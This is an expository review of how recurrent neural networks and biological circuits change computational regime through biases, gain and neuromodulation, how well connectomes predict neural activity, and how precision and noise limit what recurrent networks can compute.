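Chaos therefore requires an average squared slope above 1. If all the baselines lie well below the threshold, few units respond steeply and the activity settles. Spreading the baselines out brings more units near the threshold and can start chaos, but spreading them further leaves many units far above or below it, and the chaos stops. In the network of Rajan and colleagues, input tended to flatten the response, but here the effect of more varied input depends on how far the units start from the threshold.

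When Ogawa and colleagues slowly varied the spread of the baselines, the average activity jumped at particular values and showed hysteresis, which are two of the usual signs of a change of regime. Adjusting the baselines could also bring a network to the edge of chaos, where the theory predicts the best memory for a sequence of inputs.

The researchers then had the network make decisions in the regimes with two coexisting states. Each stimulus briefly changed the average baseline and pushed the network into one of the two states, where it remained during a delay. A readout of the average activity then gave the answer. The network made left-or-right choices in the regime with two fixed points and go-or-stop choices in the regime with a fixed point and chaos. Changing the mean and variance of the baselines switched the network from one task to the other. The network made no errors in a session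 of 100 trials.

This shows that changing two numbers can move an untrained network between regimes, but it is weaker evidence of multitasking. Both tasks require the network to store one bit, and they differ mainly in how the researchers interpreted the stimuli and states. The single unit with a self-connection could do either task. Ogawa and colleagues acknowledge that a random network has only a few such regimes and that trained networks have more.

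### Gain and the timing of a perceptual switch

Raising the gain directly changes the slopes of the units' responses, which baselines change only indirectly. Without input, raising the gain has the same effect as strengthening every recurrent weight. Wainstein, Whyte and colleagues (2025), in *Evidence from pupillometry, fMRI, and RNN modelling shows that gain neuromodulation mediates*, used gain to model how people revise their perception of an ambiguous picture.

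In the experiment, 35 people watched pictures morph in small steps from one object into another, such as a plane into a shark. Their pupils began to widen about three images before they reported seeing the new object and were widest at this switch. Wider pupils correlated with earlier switches. The researchers treated pupil size as an indirect sign of noradrenaline, a chemical messenger thought to raise the gain of neurons.

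They then trained 50 recurrent networks on a similar task. Over one second, the evidence for one category fell steadily from 1 to 0 while the evidence for another rose from 0 to 1, and the network had to report which was greater. After training, they varied a single gain shared by all the units between 0.5 and 1.5. Higher gain made the networks switch their answer from the first category to the second earlier.

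To find out why, they started the networks from 100 random states at each combination of gain and input and checked whether the activity settled. It settled quickly at every gain when the evidence clearly favoured one category. When the evidence was evenly balanced, the activity oscillated. The oscillations died away at a gain of 1.1, but at 1.5 they were large, and groups of units switched on and off in turn.

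In another version of the model, the gain g rose with the network's own uncertainty:

τg′ = 1 − g + γH

Here H is the entropy of the network's output, which is highest when the output gives the two answers equal probability, and γ sets how strongly uncertainty affects gain. With a high γ, the network's state began each trial near a fixed point for the original category, passed through an oscillating regime while the evidence was balanced, and ended near a fixed point for the new category. The oscillation sped up the switch by silencing the previously dominant units and then boosting their competitors.

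The network therefore changed regime twice during a trial while its weights stayed fixed. It performed the same task throughout, so the gain affected the timing of a computation and did not select a different one.

The evidence that the brain works this way is less direct. Wainstein and colleagues did not manipulate noradrenaline, and pupil size, their indirect measure of it, is also affected by other influences. Their model predicted that brain activity would change fastest at the moment of the switch, and they reported a matching peak in existing brain scans. But they looked for the peak in a pattern of activity they had chosen for its prominent role in switching, so the confirmation is partly circular.

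### Fixed points in a network trained on 15 tasks

Driscoll and colleagues trained all the weights of their networks and then worked out how the cue switched a network between tasks. The stimuli were directions on a circle. In a "pro" task the network had to respond in the direction of the stimulus, and in an "anti" task in the opposite direction. Some tasks required an immediate response and others a delayed one. Further tasks involved comparing, categorising or combining stimuli.

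Apart from noise, the input stays constant within each stage of a trial, so each stage has its own fixed points. The researchers located these points and determined whether small disturbances around them grew or shrank. When a task required the network to remember a direction, the fixed points during the delay formed a ring. Activity moved toward the ring from all sides but hardly drifted along it, so its position on the ring stored the direction. When the signal to respond came, the ring rotated to an orientation that the output weights could read.

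To test whether two conditions shared the same fixed points, Driscoll and colleagues blended their inputs:

u(α) = (1 − α)u₁ + αu₂

They raised α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 and tracked the fixed points. Between the delay and the response, the ring moved smoothly and was present at every step. The network's output changed from silence to a response, but they detected no bifurcation in the ring.

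The same method explained how a cue turns a pro response into an anti response. While the stimulus was on, an unstable fixed point lay between two stable ones. Changing the cue moved the unstable point, so the same stimulus sent the activity towards a different stable point. After that, both tasks used the same ring to store and produce the response.

Driscoll and colleagues call such a reusable piece of dynamics a dynamical motif. It consists of the fixed points present under a given input and the flow of activity around them that carries out a computation. Tasks that had a step in common often used the same motif for it. For example, two categorisation tasks used the same pair of fixed points to store the category, and several tasks that required memory of an exact direction used the same ring. Much larger networks without noise also shared motifs, so a shortage of units doesn't explain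 the sharing.

Not every pair of tasks was connected in this way. When the researchers gradually blended the cue for a delayed anti response into the cue for an immediate pro response, the relevant fixed point jumped to a distant location and its stability changed. A bifurcation therefore separates these tasks on that path. Driscoll and colleagues point out that another path between the cues might avoid it, so their method can provide good evidence that two tasks share a motif but can't prove that they don't.

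They also tested whether different motifs depended on different parts of the network. They grouped the units of a 128-unit network by the task stages in which their activity varied most, then silenced one group at a time. Silencing a group involved in delayed responses impaired only the tasks that required a delayed response. The ring no longer rotated properly towards the output, although the fixed points during the stimulus barely moved. Silencing a group involved in anti responses had little effect on pro tasks.

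This is causal evidence for modular computation, but the boundaries between groups were partly arbitrary, and the researchers sometimes combined neighbouring groups. The result also depends on the type of unit. In networks with tanh units, whose outputs can be negative, similar modules were patterns spread across many units instead of separate groups, so removing individual units would be a poor way to find them.

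### Learning a new task through its cue

In another experiment, Driscoll and colleagues tested how much of this repertoire came from training. They taught a network to remember a direction and then respond in the opposite one, adjusting only the input weights for the new task's cue. In a network of 256 units, this means learning 256 numbers and leaving all 65,536 recurrent weights unchanged.

Networks that had already learned the other 14 tasks learned the new one quickly. Those trained on just two tasks did about as well if one task involved an anti response and the other involved memory. Networks that had never learned an anti response, or had no earlier training, learned much more slowly or failed. Some of the networks trained only on pro tasks eventually succeeded, using a new motif for the anti response and reusing their existing memory motif.

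When the researchers repeated the test with other tasks, earlier training helped the networks learn most of them. The exceptions were two tasks that required judging whether stimuli matched. Each included a stage unlike any in the other tasks, and the networks learned them less well through the cue alone than by training all the weights.

Learning a cue is the same as learning biases, but the failures without earlier training need not contradict the theorem of Williams and colleagues. The theorem guarantees success only in sufficiently wide networks, and 256 units may be too few. The untrained networks also had a poor starting point, because in the design that Driscoll and colleagues mainly used, each unit was initially connected only to itself. Learning biases therefore could not draw on varied connections.

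Finding suitable biases can be slow even when random weights are adequate. Williams and colleagues trained only the biases of 1,024-unit networks to move a simulated arm to six targets. This took about 10,000 passes through the targets, compared with about 1,000 for a fully trained network with the same number of trainable parameters. Earlier training on related tasks can therefore greatly reduce the work of finding a useful cue.

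### How an input selects a computation

A theory of simpler networks shows how the same weights can respond to one input and ignore another. Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic (2017), in *Linking connectivity, dynamics and computations in low-rank recurrent neural networks*, studied networks whose weights are the sum of a random part and a structured part. In the simplest case, the structured part of the connection from unit j to unit i is

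P_ij = m_i n_j / N

Two lists of N numbers, m and n, determine all N² of these values. Mathematicians call such a matrix rank one. Adding up the structured signals that reach unit i gives

Σ_j P_ij tanh(x_j) = κm_i, where κ = (1/N) Σ_j n_j tanh(x_j)

The number κ measures how closely the network's activity matches the pattern n. The structured connections produce the pattern m scaled by κ, so at a fixed point the average total input to unit i is κm_i + I_i, where I_i is its external input.

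For weak activity, tanh(x) is close to x. Substituting κm_j + I_j for x_j then gives

κ = (n · I / N) / (1 − n · m / N)

An input pattern unrelated to n makes κ zero, so the structured connections have no effect. An input that resembles n produces a response along m. The overlap between n and m amplifies this response, tenfold if the overlap is 0.9. When the random part is weak and the overlap exceeds 1, the network has two stable states without any input, as a single tanh unit does when its self-connection is stronger than 1.

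Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic used this result to design a network that responds to stimulus A but not to stimulus B. They set n to the input pattern for A and m to the readout weights. The two stimuli were unrelated patterns, so only A activated the structured connections and produced an output.

They then designed a network that had to respond to stimulus A and ignore stimulus B in context A, and do the opposite in context B. The network had a pair of lists for each stimulus. The lists in each pair overlapped enough to create two stable states, and a stimulus could trigger a response by pushing the network from the lower state to the upper one.

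The context cue changed how strong a stimulus had to be to trigger that jump. For example, the single unit from earlier leaves its lower state when its bias and input add up to more than 0.533. If a stimulus adds 0.4 and the cue adds 0.2, the total is 0.6 and the unit jumps. If the cue instead subtracts 0.2, the total is 0.2 and the unit stays in its lower state. In the larger network, each cue let one stimulus trigger a response and blocked the other. The weights and readout stayed the same, so the cue alone reversed the network's rule.

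A small cue has more effect when the network is near a bifurcation. For the single unit, differentiating x = tanh(2x + b) gives

dx/db = (1 − x²)/(2x² − 1)

In the lower state, this is about 0.10 at b = 0 and 1.25 at b = 0.5. The same small change in bias therefore moves the resting state about 12 times as far at b = 0.5, near the bifurcation, as at b = 0. Slow noise also has a larger effect near the bifurcation, so the network becomes more sensitive to noise as it becomes easier to control through its bias.

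A 2025 conference abstract on World Wide, a site that lists scientific talks, describes a theory of networks that store a large number of tasks. When no task is active, the network runs a weak, noisy version of all of them at once. Selecting a task strengthens that task's effective connections until the idle state becomes unstable, and the task then dominates the network's activity. This change is a phase transition, which is the equivalent of a bifurcation for a very large network. But in the trained networks of Driscoll and colleagues, changing the cue often just moved the existing fixed points. Switching tasks can therefore happen with or without a change of regime.

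In the low-rank theory, a network with purely random weights has κ = 0 for any input unrelated to those weights, so on average it only passes the input pattern on. Williams and colleagues nevertheless obtained seven classifiers from random weights by fitting each set of biases to the particular weights in their network. Ogawa and colleagues chose their baselines without regard to individual weights. These baselines could still change collective properties, such as the number of units near threshold, and were enough to move the network between regimes. To obtain a specific complex computation, however, training has to fit either the biases to the weights or the weights to the cues. After Driscoll and colleagues trained their networks on all 15 tasks, a 1 in the right cue channel was enough to select any task.

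## What a wiring diagram predicts in living circuits and small networks

A cue can select which task a trained network performs without changing any weight. Animals also switch between behaviours without rewiring their circuits, partly by releasing chemicals that change how neurons respond. Neuroscientists have studied this in detail in the stomatogastric ganglion of crabs and lobsters, a cluster of 26 to 30 neurons that drives the muscles of the foregut. They know how its neurons connect, so they can test how well a wiring diagram, or connectome, predicts what a circuit will do.

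### One ganglion, several rhythms

The ganglion produces two main rhythms. The pyloric rhythm, which pumps and filters food, runs all the time and repeats about once a second. The gastric mill rhythm, which controls chewing, repeats every 6 to 10 seconds, and researchers can start it by stimulating neurons in nearby ganglia (*Coupling between fast and slow oscillator circuits in Cancer borealis is temperature-compensated*). Both circuits keep working when researchers remove this part of the nervous system and place it in saline (reviewed in *General Principles of Neuronal Co-transmission*), so the rhythms don't depend on feedback from the moving gut.

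A neuron's ion channels, pores that let charged atoms cross its membrane, partly determine when it fires. Each type opens and closes at particular voltages and speeds. Neuromodulators are chemicals that alter these channels or the synapses through which neurons signal to one another. The review *Dopamine* lists the effects of one neuromodulator, dopamine, on the pyloric circuit. Dopamine changes several of the neurons' currents, the strength of their synapses and even where a neuron's spikes begin. One of these currents delays a neuron's firing after inhibition. Weakening it makes the neuron fire earlier in the cycle, so its signals reach other neurons earlier.

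*Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* notes that more than 30 substances modulate the ganglion. Some can change which rhythm a neuron joins. In one species of crab, a neuron called LPG normally fires only with the pyloric rhythm. *Neuropeptide Modulation Enables Biphasic Internetwork Coordination via a Dual-Network Neuron* reports that when a particular neuropeptide is added, LPG alternates between short pyloric bursts and longer bursts in time with the gastric mill. To produce this switch, the experimenters also had to silence another neuron, LP. In the animal, the cell that releases the neuropeptide also inhibits LP.

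Neuromodulators change synapses as well as cells, so these comparisons hold only the architecture fixed. They show that one anatomical circuit can produce several rhythms, but not which chemical change is responsible. In *From the connectome to brain function*, Bargmann and Marder (2013) used such circuits to ask what researchers need to know besides connectivity. They emphasised the dynamics of individual neurons, neuromodulation and parallel circuits, and noted that the vertebrate retina has the same features.

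### A switch that the wiring diagram omits

Simulations let researchers change one property of the cells and keep everything else the same. Drion, Dethier and colleagues (2018), in *Switchable slow cellular conductances determine robustness and tunability of network states*, simulated circuits of one excitatory and one inhibitory neuron. When they applied a steady current that made the inhibitory neuron's voltage more negative, and changed nothing else, both neurons in most circuits switched from fast firing to slow, synchronised bursts.

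The switch depended on a type of calcium channel that opens about ten times more slowly than the sodium channels that start a spike. Drion and colleagues generated 1,000 circuits with random channel and synapse strengths. At one level of applied current, more than 90% of them switched. When the researchers made the calcium channels open instantly, none did. This didn't alter the wiring, the channel strengths or the currents at any steady voltage. A complete map of synapses would be identical for both versions, so no one could use it to predict which version could switch rhythms.

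### Similar activity from different circuits

Conversely, very different circuits can behave alike, which biologists call degeneracy. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of the pyloric circuit and found that widely different combinations of synapse strengths and neuron properties produced virtually indistinguishable activity.

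Prinz and colleagues suggested that real animals might also differ considerably in these properties. Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues, in *Models wagging the dog*, examined that suggestion critically in light of their own experiments and models. A simulation can show which combinations would work, but not which ones crabs have.

Even in a degenerate circuit, some properties matter more than others. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* describes 100 versions of a similar model that had different parameters but similar output. Their rhythm withstood changes in the synapses better than changes in the neurons' own channels. In this circuit, the channel properties that a connectome omits seem to matter more than the exact strengths of the connections it records.

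Degeneracy also makes it hard to predict how a circuit will respond to a neuromodulator. Two units of the kind introduced at the start of this report show why. Each obeys x′ = −x + tanh(wx + b). Unit A has a self-connection of w = 2 and a bias of b = 0.328, and unit B has w = 1 and b = −0.572. Both can rest at x = −0.90, so an observer who recorded only their resting activity could not tell them apart.

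A signal that raises both biases by 0.3 changes the regime of unit A but only slightly adjusts unit B. Unit A's bias passes 0.533, so its lower resting state disappears and its activity jumps to +0.99. Unit B's activity only moves from −0.90 to −0.78. A feedback rule that slowly raises each unit's bias until its activity becomes positive would switch both units, after an increase of about 0.21 in unit A and 0.57 in unit B.

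### Switching gaits with feedback

Fyon, Franci and colleagues (2026), in *Neuromodulation supports robust rhythmic pattern transitions in degenerate central pattern generators*, applied this kind of feedback to a simulated circuit for four-legged walking. The circuit produces a trot, in which diagonally opposite legs move together, and a gallop, in which the two front legs move together and alternate with the two hind legs. Four neurons, two for each gait, inhibit the four motor neurons that drive the legs. To change gait, the controller makes the gallop neurons fire steadily and the trot neurons fire in bursts, while the connections and their strengths stay the same.

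Each neuron has seven types of ion channel, whose strengths can vary greatly without changing how it fires. The controller therefore uses three weighted sums of the channel strengths instead of making a fixed change to each channel. These sums measure the feedback that the channels provide at fast, slow and very slow timescales. Some ranges of the sums produce bursts and others produce steady firing. The controller compares a neuron's sums with the target values and adjusts some of its channels to bring the sums to those targets.

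Fyon and colleagues generated 200 networks whose channel strengths varied up to fivefold, and all of them changed from gallop to trot. This is good evidence that feedback can cope with degeneracy. It doesn't show how often a fixed signal would have failed, because they relied on earlier research for that point instead of testing a fixed signal on the same networks. Drion and colleagues' 1,000 random circuits suggest that a fixed signal can work across varied circuits if their neurons share a suitable switch. Living circuits may also reduce the problem by combining signals. *Convergent Comodulation Reduces Interindividual Variability of Circuit Output* found that applying modulators together at moderate concentrations made the crab pyloric rhythm vary less between animals.

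The wiring still mattered in the gait model, because the connections from the gallop and trot neurons already encoded both gaits and modulation only selected between them. When Fyon and colleagues used one neuron per gait instead of two, the legs never settled into a regular pattern in any of 20 simulations.

They also used symmetry to argue that a gallop is impossible in the smaller network, but their proof has a gap. In a gallop, the front and hind neurons must keep exchanging states. If each state were a single number, the two would have to be equal at some moment, and the network's symmetry would then keep them equal. But each model neuron has a voltage and several channel variables, so two neurons can exchange states without all these variables ever matching at once. The evidence that this circuit needs two neurons per gait therefore comes from the simulations.

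### How many neurons to record

In *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) studied how well a complete connectome predicts neural activity when the properties of the individual neurons are unknown. They used pairs of simulated networks. A "teacher" network stood in for the brain, and a "student" network had the same connections but not the teacher's gains and biases. They adjusted the student until it matched the activity of a few of the teacher's neurons, then checked its predictions for the rest. Two of the teachers used fruit fly connectomes, one from the larva's movement circuits and the other from the adult's circuits for sense of direction.

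Knowing the connectome and the task is often not enough to predict the activity of individual neurons without recordings that narrow down their gains and biases. In a talk on *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran explained that networks with the same connections can perform the same task with different dynamics. This fits the finding that a network with one set of random weights can perform many tasks by learning different biases.

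With recordings from a small number of neurons, the student predicted the activity of the unrecorded ones well above chance. The minimum number of recorded neurons depended on the dimensionality of the activity (how many independent patterns it combines), not on the size of the network. Without the connectome, a student that matched the recorded neurons still couldn't predict the others.

The low-rank networks of Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic help explain why size matters so little. In the simplest of them, the connections fix the pattern of input across the units, and a single changing number, κ, scales that pattern. An observer who knows the connections and can work out κ from one recorded unit knows the structured input to every other unit, whether the network has 100 units or 100,000. If the activity depends on ten such numbers, the observer needs about ten recorded units with suitably different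 connections. Predictions of the other units' activity will still be imperfect, because their gains and biases are uncertain.

The connectome also removes most of the unknowns, because a network of 1,000 neurons can have a million connection strengths but has only 2,000 gains and biases. Real brains will be harder to predict than these teacher networks, because the simple model neurons in a student network can't match living neurons exactly. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's theory can estimate which neurons would be most informative to record next.

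### Predicting the fly's visual neurons

The strongest evidence that wiring has predictive value comes from a model built without any recordings of neural activity. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp et al., 2024) modelled 64 cell types in the fruit fly's motion-detecting circuits. The model had 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections but only 734 adjustable parameters, because neurons of the same type shared a resting voltage and a time constant, and all connections between the same two types shared one strength per synapse.

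Lappalainen and colleagues trained 50 copies of the model to detect motion in film clips, and compared the model neurons' responses with measurements from 26 earlier studies. The median prediction of whether a cell type responds more to light or to dark was right for all 32 types whose preference was already known. The models also correctly predicted that T4 neurons detect the motion of bright edges and T5 neurons detect the motion of dark ones.

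The researchers then removed different kinds of information to find out what the predictions depended on.

| Information in the model | Quality of the predictions |
|---|---|
| Full connectome, random parameters, no training on the task | Good for light or dark preference, poor for motion |
| Training on the task, but only the connections between cell types | Poor |
| Training on the task, with individual connections and their signs but no synapse counts | Good for light or dark preference and for which cells detect motion, but not for the direction they prefer |
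| Training on the task, with connections, signs and synapse counts | Good for all three |

Even the full model left some ambiguity. One kind of T4 cell responds to upward motion in real flies. Among the 50 trained models, these cells preferred upward motion in some, preferred downward motion in others, and had no preference in the rest. The average task error was 5.297 in the upward group and 5.316 in the downward group, a difference of less than 0.4%, so performance was little help in identifying the mechanism. But one measurement of a T4 cell's preferred direction was enough to select the right group, and the models in that group also made correct predictions about two of the cell types that inhibit T4.

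Sparse wiring probably contributed to this success, because each missing connection is one fewer strength to estimate. Lappalainen and colleagues tested this idea on artificial networks that classified handwritten digits. They trained new networks with the same connections as the originals and measured how closely the activity of matching neurons agreed. The typical correlation was 0.85 when 10% of the possible connections were present and 0.38 when 80% were. When the new networks also had noisy estimates of the connection strengths, the correlation was above 0.9 at every density. Knowing which neurons connect can therefore be enough to predict activity well in a sparse network, but a dense network also requires information about connection strengths.

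### Does real wiring learn faster?

A connectome could predict what each neuron does without making a network better at learning. *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* (Dhiman, 2026) tested whether the fly's wiring improves learning, using a network of the same size built with the same modelling software. In the initial comparison, the fly's wiring seemed far better than random wiring. After five training steps, the network with the fly's wiring had an error of 0.514, compared with 0.698 for the randomly wired one, and its neurons were much less active.

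That comparison was unfair because both networks started with parameters already trained for the fly's wiring. When Dhiman started them from the same random parameters, the difference in error almost disappeared. A smaller difference in activity remained, but it also disappeared when Dhiman used a stricter control, which rearranged the fly's connections but kept each neuron's number of inputs and outputs. Across five such rearrangements, the average error was 0.517, compared with 0.516 for the real wiring.

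These controls undermine the original evidence for an advantage, but they are weak evidence that no advantage exists. Dhiman made about 250,000 swaps among 1.5 million connections. Each swap changes two connections, so at least two-thirds of the fly's wiring stayed in place. Training also lasted only five or ten steps. The network had to output the direction of motion as a point on a circle of radius 1. If the error is averaged over the point's two coordinates, as is usual, always outputting (0, 0) would give an error of 0.5. By that standard, neither network had begun to learn the task, so the comparison couldn't show which would learn it better.

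Dhiman's results are compatible with those of Lappalainen and colleagues. Many differently wired networks may be able to detect motion equally well, but predicting which of the fly's cells prefer upward motion requires the fly's own wiring.

### What small architectures can learn

Talpir and Schneidman (2026), in *Identifying structural design principles shaping the computational abilities of recurrent neural networks*, measured how wiring affects capacity by training every possible network of three or four neurons without self-connections. Three neurons can be wired in 64 ways, and there are 256 yes-or-no functions of three input bits. Four neurons can be wired in 4,096 ways, and there are 65,536 functions of four input bits. The researchers trained each network separately on each function, keeping its wiring fixed, up to ten times from different starting weights. They counted a function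 as learned if the network ever got every input right.

Some four-neuron networks learned almost every function, but most learned only a few. Networks with the same number of connections often differed greatly in capacity, and some sparse networks did better than denser ones. Short cycles, in which a signal returns to its starting neuron after two or three connections, helped most. The number of connections and the numbers of two- and three-neuron cycles together predicted a network's capacity almost as well as its complete wiring diagram. Dambre and colleagues' theorem limits total capacity by the number of independent variables, while these results show how much the arrangement of connections can matter when that number stays the same.

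The way the networks run explains part of this. The input bits set the neurons' starting states, and the output is read from the neurons after exactly three steps. A bit can therefore affect the answer only by travelling along three connections in a row. In a three-neuron network without cycles, no route is that long, so the final state is the same for every input and the network can learn only the two constant functions. This applies to 25 of the 64 three-neuron wiring patterns. A four-neuron network without cycles has at most one such route, so its answer can depend on only one bit.

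Talpir and Schneidman suggest that cycles act as a short-term memory. To rule out that cycles merely spread information widely, they built larger networks that had no three-neuron cycles but let signals reach as many neurons as possible within three steps. These networks performed poorly. But their measure of reach also counted neurons that a signal reached after one or two steps, even if the signal had disappeared before the readout. The control therefore does not show that cycles do more than keep information in the network until then.

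Larger networks of this kind did surprisingly badly, even when fully connected. With five neurons they learned only a small fraction of the functions, and with six or more they learned almost none. This may be because the number of answers to get right grows faster than the number of adjustable parameters. A fully connected network of N neurons has N² + N + 1 parameters, while a function of N bits has 2^N answers. That is 21 parameters for 16 answers with four neurons, 31 for 32 with five, and 43 for 64 with six. Adding neurons that received no input of their own greatly improved accuracy, even when connections were sparse. Extra three-neuron cycles improved it further, except in large, dense networks that already had many.

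Together, the results for small and larger networks are strong evidence that wiring limits what a network can learn.

### Architectures with one regime or several

For some very small networks, mathematicians can work out every regime that an architecture allows. Curto, Langdon and Morrison (2020), in *Combinatorial Geometry of Threshold-Linear Networks*, studied networks that obey

x_i′ = −x_i + [Σ_j W_ij x_j + b_i]₊

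The brackets with a plus sign replace any negative value with zero. Every neuron receives a positive external input b_i and inhibits every other neuron, so all the weights between neurons are negative. Curto and colleagues define a regime by the set of neuron groups that can be active together at a fixed point, stable or unstable.

If two neurons each receive an external input of 1 and inhibit each other with a weight of −1.5, the circuit has two stable states, with one neuron active in each. When only neuron 1 is active, it settles at 1, and neuron 2 receives a total input of 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 and stays silent. By symmetry, the reverse can also happen. If both weights are −0.5 instead, a silent neuron receives 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and starts to fire. The only fixed point then has both neurons active at about 0.67.

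Curto and colleagues summarise such differences in a graph. When all the external inputs are 1, they draw an arrow from one neuron to another if the first inhibits the second with a weight between −1 and 0. For two neurons, this graph determines the regime completely. For three, there are 16 possible graphs. Five of them allow only one regime, whatever the weights, and the other 11 allow two to four. A network with one of those 11 graphs can change regime without changing its graph if a neuron's inhibition of one target is adjusted relative to its inhibition of the other.

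These graphs contain more information than an ordinary wiring diagram. Every neuron inhibits every other one, so a diagram showing only which connections exist would be the same for all 16. The external input also affects the graph. In one three-neuron example, Curto and colleagues lowered the input to neuron 2 from 0.40 to 0.25 without changing the weights. Neuron 2 went from being active at every fixed point to being active at none. An architecture can guarantee a single regime, but in these networks we can only establish this if we know how strong the inhibition is relative to the input.

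### Choosing the next measurement

When a wiring diagram leaves several behaviours possible, the most useful information to add is the unknown property that determines which one occurs. In the threshold-linear networks, that property is the relative strength of inhibition. In the fly model it was the preferred direction of one type of cell, and in the two-neuron circuits of Drion and colleagues it was the speed of a calcium channel. Measuring every property of every neuron is rarely practical, but recordings of activity can narrow down many unknowns at once.

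What an experimenter does during the recording matters as much as which neurons they record. Units A and B both rest at −0.90, so recording them at rest for longer would not separate them. A small push would. If the bias rises by 0.01, unit A moves by about 0.0031 and unit B by about 0.0023. For a unit of this type, with resting state x and movement r per unit of added bias, the self-connection is

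w = 1/(1 − x²) − 1/r

This gives 2 for unit A and 1 for unit B. The resting state then gives the bias, and the observer can predict that an increase of 0.3 will make unit A jump but not unit B.

In a larger circuit, the equivalent experiment would combine the connectome with recordings from a few well-chosen neurons, made while the experimenter varies the input or applies a neuromodulator. Several models could fit recordings from a single chemical state but respond differently when that state changes. The recordings therefore need to include the conditions for which the researcher wants predictions, or small steps towards them.

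## Running time, precision and memory: when the class of solvable problems changes

Recording a circuit's activity or perturbing it slightly can show how it behaves under particular conditions, but not which problems it could solve for inputs of any length. A change in that set of problems is the strictest criterion for a different regime. Theorists study it by sorting problems into computational classes, each containing the problems that a certain kind of machine can solve for inputs of any length, within limits such as a fixed amount of memory.

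Two problems illustrate the main differences. Parity is the problem of deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s. The permutation problem is to find the final order of five cups in a row after a long list of rearrangements. A machine that reads one symbol at a time needs little memory for either, because it only has to track one bit for parity and one of 120 possible orders for the cups. Both problems are regular, which means that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve them for inputs of any length.

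Parity and tracking the cups differ when a machine has to process the whole input at once. Parity has a shortcut: count all the 1s together and check whether the total is odd. Nobody has found a comparable shortcut for tracking the cups, where the order of the rearrangements matters.

### A tape stored in two numbers

With unlimited precision and time, a recurrent network can solve far more than regular problems. Siegelmann and Sontag (1992), in *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets*, proved that such a network can simulate any Turing machine, an idealised computer with a fixed set of rules and an unlimited tape. Each unit adds up its inputs and clips the result to between 0 and 1. The network has a fixed number of units, so it must store the tape's contents in the digits of their activity.

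Siegelmann and Sontag cut the tape at the machine's current position and treated the two halves as stacks, in which only the top item is accessible. They stored each stack as a fraction in base 4, with the digit 1 standing for a 0-bit and the digit 3 for a 1-bit. A stack with a 1 on top of a 0 becomes

q = 3/4 + 1/16 = 0.8125

The network adds a 0-bit on top by computing q/4 + 1/4. It removes the 1-bit by computing 4q − 3, which here gives 0.25, the code for a stack holding a single 0. It reads the top bit by computing 4q − 2 and clipping the result, which here takes 1.25 to 1. If the top bit were 0, q would be below 1/2 and the clipped result would be 0. One unit is always enough to read the top bit because the code never produces values between 1/2 and 3/4.

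A network of 1,058 units built in this way can run any program. It takes about four steps for each step of the Turing machine it simulates, plus some time to read the input. This ability depends on the shape of the units' response curve. If the units have hard thresholds instead, each is either on or off, and the network can solve only regular problems.

### What finite precision and noise take away

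Each item added to a stack takes up two more binary digits, so roughly 15 items fill a 32-bit number, as Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) point out in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*. More generally, a network of N units with b bits each has at most 2^(Nb) states. *On the Computational Power of RNNs* (2019) proves that simple recurrent networks with finite precision recognise exactly the regular problems.

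A counter needs much less precision than a stack, because it requires only one more bit each time the count doubles. A 32-bit floating-point number can count in ones to about 16.8 million. Weiss and colleagues showed that an LSTM can use its memory cells as counters, while a similar design called the GRU cannot count reliably because its state stays between −1 and 1. They trained small networks of both kinds to recognise a run of a's followed by an equally long run of b's, using runs of up to 100. The LSTM worked well up to runs of 256, but the GRU began accepting strings with one b too many at runs of 39. On 1,000 test strings, the LSTM scored 100% and the GRU 87.0%. A counter with a fixed number of bits is still a finite-state machine, so the two networks differ in how long an input they can handle in practice.

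Noise imposes a similar limit even when precision and time are unlimited. In *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*, Maass and Orponen proved that any amount of analog noise that meets a mild smoothness condition restricts recurrent networks to regular problems. The result also covers networks of spiking neurons. For every regular problem, some network can still solve it without error if the noise changes each unit's activity by no more than a sufficiently small amount.

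Gaussian noise is more damaging because it occasionally moves the state a long way. According to Maass and Sontag's *A Precise Characterization of the Class of Languages Recognized by Neural Nets*, a network with such noise can solve a problem at every length only if the answer for long strings depends only on a fixed number of symbols at the end. This rules out parity, the cups and even checking whether a string begins with 0. At each step, the noise makes the effects of different past inputs slightly more alike, until the network can't reliably distinguish them.

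This limit may matter only for very long inputs. Suppose a stored bit flips with probability p at each step. After r steps, the probability that it has its original value is

½ + ½(1 − 2p)^r

If a stored bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping at each step, it is correct 99.9% of the time after 1,000 steps but only 57% of the time after a million.

### Parity with a single number

A network can solve parity without high precision if its state can alternate. Consider a recurrence with a single number as its state:

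h(t) = a(t)h(t−1), with h(0) = 1

Let a(t) be −1 when the input bit is 1 and +1 when it is 0. The string 1, 0, 1, 1 then produces the states −1, −1, +1, −1. The final state is −1 because the string contains an odd number of 1s. This works for strings of any length, and the state takes only two values.

If a(t) is restricted to the range from 0 to 1 and the input is a string of 1s, the state after k steps is a^k. This stays constant if a is 0 or 1 (after the first step) and shrinks towards zero otherwise. At a = 0.5, a 32-bit number reaches exactly zero after about 150 steps and stops changing, while the correct answer keeps alternating. Adding an input term to the recurrence doesn't help, because under constant input the state then either approaches a limit from one side or keeps growing. With a = 1 the network could count the 1s, but the count would eventually exceed its precision.

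When the input is constant, as in a string of 1s, a factor of −1 makes the network alternate between two states. A factor between 0 and 1 can't produce this cycle, so whether the network can solve the problem at every length depends on the kind of dynamics available to it.

The same restriction affected several recent language-model designs. Linear recurrent networks, such as Mamba and DeltaNet, update their state with a matrix that depends on the input, and the matrix's eigenvalues play the role of a. In the standard versions, these eigenvalues all lie between 0 and 1. Grazzi, Siems and colleagues proved that a finite-precision network of this kind, with any fixed number of layers, can solve parity at every length only if at least one layer can have a negative or complex eigenvalue (*Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, 2024).

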